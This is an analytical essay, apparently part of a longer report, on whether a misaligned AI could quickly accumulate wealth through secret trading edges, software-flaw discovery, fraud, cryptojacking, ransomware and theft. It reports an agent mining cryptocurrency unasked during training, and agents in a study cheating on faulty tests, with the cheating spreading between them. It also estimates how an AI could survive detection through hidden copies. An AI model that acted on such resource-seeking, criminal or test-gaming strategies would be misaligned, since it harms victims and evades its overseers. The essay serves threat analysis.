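Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* describes finance professor Bradford Cornell's analysis of the fund. Medallion's returns averaged 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. Cornell took these figures from a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. After fees, the average was about 39 percent.

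Cornell calculated that $100 invested in Renaissance's Medallion fund in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by 2018. At that rate, about 63 percent a year, $1 million would have become $4 trillion. The fund's actual trading gains were much smaller, a little over $100 billion by Zuckerman's count, as quoted in Livewire Markets' *How Warren Buffett has trounced “the world’s greatest hedge fund manager”*. Renaissance limited the fund's size and paid out profits instead of reinvesting them all. Medallion held around $5 billion for most of 2002 to 2009 and no more than $10 billion from 2010 to 2018.

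Guo and Liu, in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, argue against compounding the yearly returns of a fund that keeps changing size. They use Medallion's size and profits over time to estimate a compound return of 31.8 percent a year before fees, and they estimate that Simons's own wealth grew by 25.6 percent a year over the 33 years to 2020. The higher figures describe what the method earned on the money in use, while the lower ones better indicate how fast its owners could get rich.

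A small agent would not reach the size limit for a long time, so the higher rate is more relevant to its early years. If it started with $10,000 and grew by 63 percent a year, it would reach $10 billion in about 28 years. After that, if it faced the same limit as Medallion, its profit would stay at around $6 billion a year.

Even Renaissance could not earn its Medallion fund's returns on much more money. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that Medallion made 25 percent after fees in 2016, while two of the firm's larger funds made 21.5 and 10.7 percent. *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (Whyte, 2020) reported a gap of 17 to 19 percentage points. The larger funds' managers worked for the firm that owned the secret, so not knowing it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

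Some early observers doubted that the returns were as good as they looked. A post on the economics blog Econbrowser compared Medallion with a strategy that would have earned 41 percent a year from 1992 to 1999, in effect by selling insurance against market crashes. Such a strategy looks excellent until a crash comes. But Medallion made money in 2008, when markets crashed, so it probably didn't use a strategy like this.

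Secrecy doesn't fully explain Medallion's record either. Zuckerman, quoted in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, credits cheap borrowing, talented staff, better data and the willingness to limit the fund's size. Medallion is also famous because it succeeded. Many other trading firms guard their methods just as carefully and earn ordinary returns, so secrecy can only protect an edge that a firm already has.

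### Copying on public blockchains

Public blockchains make copying unusually easy. *BACKRUNNER* (2024) explains that a transaction normally waits in a public holding area, the mempool, until a block includes it. Other programs can check what each waiting transaction would do. If a transaction would make a profit, a program can submit its own version and pay a higher fee to go first. The copier doesn't have to understand why the trade is profitable.

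Qin, Livshits and colleagues (2023), in *The Blockchain Imitation Game*, built a tool that does this automatically. They estimate that a single copier using it could have made about $149 million on Ethereum and $43 million on another blockchain, BNB Smart Chain, in the year to July 2022. With several copiers, competing bids would have used up much of that profit. They also suggest that validators could use the technique defensively, by copying a theft and carrying it out before the thief does.

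Copying can take much less skill than discovery. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021), the first large-scale study of the practice on Ethereum, found that the copying programs used no advanced techniques and that example code was easy to find. A trader can avoid the mempool by sending a transaction privately to whoever assembles the block, but has to trust that party not to copy it. Private submission protects the trade only until the block is published, after which anyone can study the transaction and look for similar opportunities.

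### Finding the same thing independently

An agent can hide its trades and its code, but it can't stop others from searching in the same places. Suppose each of *n* rivals has an independent chance *r* of finding the secret in any month. If *r* is small, the secret lasts an average of roughly

1 / (*nr*) months.

If *r* is 1 percent, that is 100 months with one rival, ten months with ten rivals and one month with a hundred. A hundred copies of the same model count as fewer than a hundred rivals, because they tend to overlook the same things.

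Software flaws provide some of the best data on how often this happens, because developers can see when two people report the same one. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that other people rediscovered 12.7 percent of the flaws in their data, compared with earlier estimates of 1 to 9 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. In both, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

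AI seems to have made rediscovery more common. In May 2026, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that people were reporting "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) said that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaws within days of each other. Another participant in the discussion had reported about a dozen AI-found flaws to one project without hearing of any duplicates, though busy developers don't always tell people that their reports are duplicates.

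*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which 24 combinations of AI model and supporting software searched the same program for flaws that were not yet public. In two runs each, the combinations found 265 confirmed flaws between them. The best combination found 60 percent of these, and only 14 percent were found by just one model. An agent could therefore keep many of its discoveries to itself if it had one strong rival, but few if it had two dozen. The test probably exaggerates the overlap, because the same scanning software chose which files every model examined.

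Rivals may not need the best models. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had already found with AI. The best model found 65. All ten found the same 21 flaws, mostly in web applications, and all missed another 11, mostly in more complex infrastructure code. The researchers work for AISLE and told the models which files to examine. The flaws were also public by then, so some may have been in the models' training data.

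Obscure discoveries last longer, partly because finding them takes luck. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran the same models on the same code five times. A model that found a flaw also reported by a conventional scanner usually found it in all five runs. But about half of the models' additional reports appeared in only one run. Some of those were probably false alarms, so the result is only weak evidence about real flaws.

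An agent's secrets also last longer when it is more capable than its rivals. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none, although a longer search might have found more. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the best model, Sol, found 116 distinct flaws and the second best, Opus, found 56, so Opus missed at least 60 of the flaws Sol found.

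An agent can lose a secret edge when someone else independently discovers the same thing. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites. Calif thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model, but Google's Wiz team independently found the same flaw and a second one a few weeks later, using Gemini 4 Argon as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

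The other case involved Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays people to demonstrate unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says the browser maker Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw two days before the contest, after it was found with GPT-5.5, and that five of the six Firefox entries were then withdrawn. Security Point Break (2026) instead credits the fix to a report from a researcher whom the contest had turned away. In both accounts, one outsider's report made several contestants' secrets worthless.

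A discovery can still remain secret long enough to be useful. The security company Searchlight Cyber found several flaws in the web-hosting software cPanel with AI's help, then learned that attackers had been exploiting one of them for two months.

Trading signals are harder to compare, because firms rarely publish them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and De Simone, 2026) found that leading language models made similar decisions in a simulated market, and that more capable models behaved more alike. If that holds in real markets, trading secrets will become shorter-lived as AI improves. But the models also made the same mistakes when they received the same misinformation. An agent that avoided a mistake its peers shared could profit from all of them, and the mistake might keep them from noticing the opportunity.

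Firms can also converge on a strategy without seeing one another's programs. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a news-trading strategy whose five-year Sharpe ratio fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, when better language models became widely available. The paper attributes the decline to crowding, though the decline alone can't prove that crowding caused it.

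Agents that use the same model can get different results. In one experiment in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), eight Kimi K3 agents given disguised market data had returns ranging from a loss of 15.7 percent to a gain of 25 percent. A copy of a popular model might therefore find something the other copies miss, at least for a while.

A short-lived secret would not make a poor agent rich. If an edge doubles the agent's money every month but lasts only two months, $10,000 becomes $40,000. To reach $10 billion, the agent would need ten such edges in a row, and the last two would have to keep working with more than a billion dollars.

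### What hiding costs

Renaissance hid its methods but not its existence, so its banks, investors and employees knew whom they were dealing with. A misaligned AI may have to hide what it is, which would make the other advantages of Renaissance's Medallion fund much harder to obtain.

A hidden agent that can't borrow could grow much more slowly than a firm that can. Suppose a method earns 12 percent a year on every dollar traded, and loans cost 5 percent. A firm that borrows $5 for each $1 it puts in would earn 47 percent a year on its own money (6 × 12 − 5 × 5). At that rate, $10,000 would take about 36 years to become $10 billion. The hidden agent would earn 12 percent and need about 122 years.

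The agent would also have trouble raising money from investors or selling its method. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A seller with a good reputation can ask buyers to trust it, but an anonymous agent would have to reveal more of the method or show a record of its trades, either of which would help imitators. If it sold services instead, it couldn't advertise widely or offer references without risking exposure, and large companies would want to know whom they were hiring.

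Outside help creates more opportunities for leaks. Fixing the PHP flaws required cooperation between PHP's developers, AI companies and security firms. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that these groups tried to keep the flaws quiet until the patches were ready and almost succeeded. An AI could avoid some of this risk by using copies of itself as staff, since they would be less likely than human employees to leave for a competitor. But the copies could not supply a bank's credit or a well-known company's reputation.

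An agent can also earn lawful income from some secrets only by giving them up. In the Windows study, an open-weight DeepSeek model found 19 flaws for about $11 each. The researchers estimated that the flaws could earn $68,000 in bounties, more than 300 times the cost of finding them. To collect the money, an agent would have to report the flaws, and bounty programmes usually pay only the first person to report each one. Waiting is risky because anyone can download the same model and run the same search. An agent that keeps a flaw to itself can profit from it only by selling it to someone else or using it to break in.

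## Does breaking the law let an agent escape the competition?

An agent that commits fraud or breaks into computers can earn money that most other agents don't pursue, because their owners obey the law. This third reply from critics challenges the competition argument's assumption of free entry.

Suppose a fraud brings in $1,000 for $10 of computing. A thousand lawful agents could notice this and none of them would join in. The risk of prison also keeps many people out, which leaves more money for those who accept it. An AI can't go to prison, so it could earn that extra money without taking the risk. If it also ran on stolen processors, it would pay almost nothing for computing.

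An AI that wants power still has a lot to lose if somebody discovers it. An agent that doubles its money every month needs 20 months to turn $10,000 into $10 billion. With a 5 percent chance of discovery each month, the AI would have only a 36 percent chance of lasting that long. Copies on other machines would improve those odds, although investigators who found one copy would know what to look for.

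### Mining on stolen machines

Many cryptocurrencies reward people for mining, which means running the computers that maintain the currency's records. Suppose a network pays out $1 million a day, divided in proportion to computing power, and each machine costs $10 a day in electricity and hardware. Miners keep adding machines as long as each one earns more than $10 a day. They stop at 100,000 machines, when mining just covers its costs.

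A thief who secretly mines on 100 of other people's machines receives $1,000 a day and keeps all of it. Lawful competitors can't remove this profit, because they switch off their own machines if each earns less than $10 a day. But a stolen machine earns no more than any other, and machines bought with the $1,000 would earn only an ordinary return, so the thief can grow quickly only by stealing more. If the thief doubled the number every month, it would need 102,400 after ten months, more than the whole network had at the start. Beyond 100,000, adding machines would only spread the same $1 million a day over more of them.

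Owners also take their machines back. If they typically notice after 20 days, the thief has to find five new machines a day just to keep 100. Other thieves are looking for poorly defended machines too, so such machines become the scarce input.

According to *Let It Flow* (2025), a research agent at Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency on the company's processors during training, although nobody had asked it to.

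Free computing helps less with other kinds of work. In the earlier example of the product manual, it would save the agent $5 per job, but the agent would still have to pay $20 to have the manual checked.

### An overfished sea

Criminals also compete with each other. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords) to fishing in waters open to everyone. Boats keep arriving until the average catch pays no better than other work. By then there are so many boats that they catch fewer fish in total than a smaller fleet would. Phishers similarly reduce how much they can steal, because their victims have less money left and become more careful with it.

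Suppose each fraudster earns $100,000 a year, minus $100 for every fraudster. Five hundred of them would take the most in total, $25 million, or $50,000 each. But if they could earn only $20,000 in other jobs, more people would join until there were 800, each earning $20,000. The total would then be $16 million. If new software made the fraud easy enough for people who could earn only $10,000 elsewhere, the first to use it would do well for a while, but the number of fraudsters would rise to 900 and the total would fall to $9 million. If AI agents could do the same work for $100 a year, 999 of them would share about $100,000.

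Herley told Dark Reading that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs" (*Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*). In this model, the danger of arrest raises earnings only if it leaves too few willing recruits. Herley and Florêncio cite English privateers who plundered Spanish and French ships in the 1620s. Danger and poor information kept competitors away at first, but the excess profits disappeared within four years.

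They estimated that phishing cost Americans about $61 million a year, and divided this by the 113,000 participants that other researchers had counted in an online criminal market, which gives about $540 each. The estimate is probably too low, because they multiplied the number of victims by the median reported loss of $200. They used the median because a few exaggerated claims could have inflated the average of $886. Using the average would give about $2,400 each, which is still a poor income. But not all of the 113,000 were phishers, and an average is a poor guide to what the most successful ones earned.

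The argument applies most clearly to fraud that takes little skill, such as the fake streams that Deezer found on AI-generated music. An AI with many equally capable competitors should not expect to get rich from such fraud.

### Ransomware: more attacks, less money from each

Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money. Their recent results look a lot like overfishing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Victims paid about $820 million in 2025, 8 percent less than the year before, although the number of victims rose 50 percent. Income per victim therefore fell about 39 percent, and the share of victims who paid fell from 63 to 29 percent.

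Chainalysis usually revises these totals upwards as it identifies more payments. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* notes that the 2024 figure rose from $813 million to $892 million within a year, and that the 2025 figure may eventually pass $900 million. Even then, income per victim would have fallen by about a third. Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026) summarises a separate count by TRM Labs, in which payments held steady at around $850 million while the number of victims named on gangs' websites rose by more than 40 percent. The victim counts depend on the gangs' claims, which may be exaggerated.

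Ransomware attacks have kept rising. Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, reports 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that just under 21 percent of clients paid in the 29 negotiations one security firm handled that quarter, down from 50 percent a year earlier. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000 over the same period. The gangs' average income per negotiation therefore fell from $120,000 to about $66,000, though only six clients paid, so one large ransom could have changed the result.

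Entry also seems to be easy. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Check Point that the ten leading groups accounted for less than half of the activity in that quarter. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond, reported in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that no group was responsible for more than 6 percent of cases. Ransomware is much less concentrated than arbitrage on Ethereum, where three searchers took around 90 percent of the revenue.

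Besides competition among gangs, the decline could be due to victims becoming better at restoring their systems and less willing to pay for a promise of silence. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows one gang, CL0P, through five similar campaigns of mass data theft. In the first, in 2021, about a quarter of the victims paid, and CL0P probably made tens of millions of dollars. By the fifth, in late 2025, Coveware thought the approach was becoming less effective. An AI that repeated a successful crime could run into the same problem even if it had no rivals, because its victims would learn.

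### Does AI raise the income from each scam?

Scam income has not followed the same course. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), a Chainalysis executive told a US Senate committee that scammers received at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and that the total would probably exceed $17 billion once the company identified more of the payments. That would be a record, set while AI was making scams cheaper to run. In Herley and Florêncio's model, cheaper fraud lowers total income only if fraudsters have already overfished the pool of potential victims, so scammers may not have reached that point. The pool may also have grown as more people bought cryptocurrency.

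The money also doesn't seem to have fallen to the level of low-skill wages. Burns Koven cites estimates that criminals hold hundreds of thousands of trafficked people in scam compounds, many of them in Southeast Asia. If half a million people worked in the industry, $17 billion would come to $34,000 each, several times an ordinary wage in a country like Myanmar. The operators keep most of that. Running a compound takes money, guards and often protection from local officials, so setting one up is harder for newcomers than sending phishing emails. An AI that could do the work without a compound would avoid those obstacles, but so would every other criminal with a similar AI.

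Chainalysis also compared scams that had bought services from AI vendors, such as face-swapping software, with scams that had no visible payments to such vendors.

| | Linked to AI vendors | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median income per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average payments received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

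The AI-linked scams received about nine times as many payments a day as the others, but each payment seems to have been about the same size. Dividing daily income by daily payments gives roughly $138 for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others, though this is approximate because it divides a median by an average. The similar amounts suggest that AI helped scammers handle more victims at once but did little to increase the size of each payment.

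AI may not have caused the whole difference, because large and successful operations are more likely to buy extra tools. The testimony also says that scams using ready-made phishing kits took in 688 times as much as ordinary ones. A kit that anyone can buy is very unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 688, so much of that gap must come from who buys the kits. The same is probably true of AI, to a lesser degree.

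Complaints to the FBI point to larger losses per victim when AI is involved, but they have a similar weakness. According to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from online crime that year in just over a million complaints. AI featured in 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, compared with about $20,000 overall. But $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. These scams made up 71 percent of AI-related losses but only 41 percent of all losses, and they tend to cost victims a lot with or without AI. Many victims also can't tell whether a scammer used AI.

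Burns Koven expects nearly all scams to use AI soon. An early user might then lose its advantage, since its rivals would also be contacting nine times as many people. A misaligned AI could still make a lot of money before then. A single operation that made $3.2 million, the average for those linked to AI, would bring in 320 times the AI's original $10,000, before costs.

### Thefts that few can carry out

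The largest thefts support the critics much more strongly. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, reports that North Korean hackers took about 59 percent of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025. In October 2026, hackers took around $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Matthews (2026), in *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, writes that the tracing firm TRM Labs attributed this theft to the same North Korean unit that had stolen $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, the year before.

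The Binance theft was worth about 65 times the combined yearly profit of the leading Ethereum searchers and Polymarket's arbitrageurs. Very few other criminals could have carried it out, so free entry does little to limit the income from the hardest crimes. One theft of this size would let a poor agent skip years of compounding, which no lawful business described so far could do.

North Korea's hackers have experience, a large organisation and a government that won't arrest them. A misaligned AI would lack these advantages and would need enough skill to compensate. If it were no more capable than other AIs, it would also need a careless victim, because an exchange could use equally capable AIs to find the same weaknesses first.

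### Defenders close an opening for everyone

A rival that finds the same software flaw as a misaligned AI takes part of the profit, but a developer who fixes the flaw removes all of it, except from systems whose owners don't install the fix. When PHP's developers fixed the flaws that researchers had found with AI, they stopped every attacker from using them on updated systems, including any who had discovered them independently.

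Criminals who exploit the same flaw also endanger one another. Suppose each gang using a flaw independently has a 5 percent chance per month of alerting defenders. The chance that the flaw goes unnoticed for a month falls from 95 percent with one gang to about 60 percent with ten. Even a very careful misaligned AI could therefore lose a valuable flaw because a clumsier criminal had found it too.

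Developers can't stop people from trusting a convincing caller, but banks and exchanges can stop some payments. Burns Koven of Chainalysis says that tracing a single payment to a scam often reveals hundreds of other victims and the services the scammers use, and recommends using AI to warn customers or block a transfer before the money leaves. Chainalysis sells tools for this, so it has an interest in recommending them. Even with these tools, scammers can switch to new accounts, and banks are reluctant to stop customers from spending their own money.

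### The costs of being a criminal

A thief also has to make stolen money usable. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks. Those networks had nearly 1,800 active digital wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier. An AI could therefore probably find someone willing to launder its money, and competition among launderers may keep the price down. But the AI would have to give up part of its income and trust people who might steal the rest.

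An agent that broke the law couldn't sue a launderer who disappeared with its money. Criminal marketplaces partly solve this by publishing ratings and holding payments until both sides have done their part. But when the US Treasury cut off one of the largest, Huione, from the American financial system, the marketplace effectively shut down, and many of its vendors moved to other platforms. Experienced criminals also take advantage of beginners. Herley and Florêncio suggest that people who have found phishing unprofitable earn more by selling tools and services to newcomers who still believe in easy money.

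Broken promises can reduce other criminals' income too. In 2026, leaked internal messages from the extortion group Silent Ransom Group identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. Coveware uses the leak to argue that such payments buy very little, and nearly 80 percent of the cases it handled that quarter ended without a payment. A misaligned AI that always kept its word would have trouble convincing victims that it would, because they couldn't distinguish it from gangs that don't.

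Exchanges and governments can also take back some of the money. After the Binance theft, cryptocurrency platforms froze $2.7 billion, and the US Justice Department obtained court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of it, according to *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports $4.4 billion in frozen Tether, a widely used cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, and nearly 5,800 arrests across 97 countries.

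Together, these losses can take more than half of what a thief steals. Suppose a thief takes $1,000 and platforms freeze 43 percent of it, the same share as in the Binance case. If a launderer keeps a fifth of the rest and partners run off with the money one time in ten, the thief ends up with about $410 on average. If the fraud cost $10, it would still be extremely profitable. The Binance hackers may have kept up to $3.6 billion, so these losses don't rule out an enormous gain from a single theft.

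### Will law-breaking stay rare among AI agents?

The critics assume that most of a misaligned AI's peers obey the law. But human criminals already use AI, so a misaligned AI would have illegal competitors even if no other agent turned to crime on its own. It would have more of them if law-breaking spread between agents. Some agents have already fixed prices in simulations, and one large study found that cheating can spread quickly.

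*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could report the problem or submit correct code and accept the failure. In the first experiment, 7 percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent cheated.

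Rejecting cheats gave only limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Honest warnings helped more. In one set of teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

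The results also varied by model and by task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. But all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rules on their second problem.

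Vaid's study shows that an agent that obeys a rule when working alone may break it after seeing others do so. So it is risky to assume that a misaligned AI's peers will stay honest because they passed tests individually. But the study is only weak evidence about whether those peers would commit fraud. The cheating agents broke an instruction about a test, took nobody's money and faced no law enforcement. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Developers also train models specifically to refuse to help with serious crimes, and that training may hold up better than a rule about one faulty test.

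The agents in the study could also read their teammates' code, so they saw both a method that worked and evidence that the system tolerated it. A misaligned AI that had found a profitable fraud would try to hide both. Its competitors would be more likely to copy crimes that become public, such as a scam that thousands of people report. If many agents copied these crimes, the misaligned AI would earn less from each, but people would face more attacks. Herley and Florêncio made the same point about phishing, and thought the loss of trust in email and online shopping mattered more than the stolen money.
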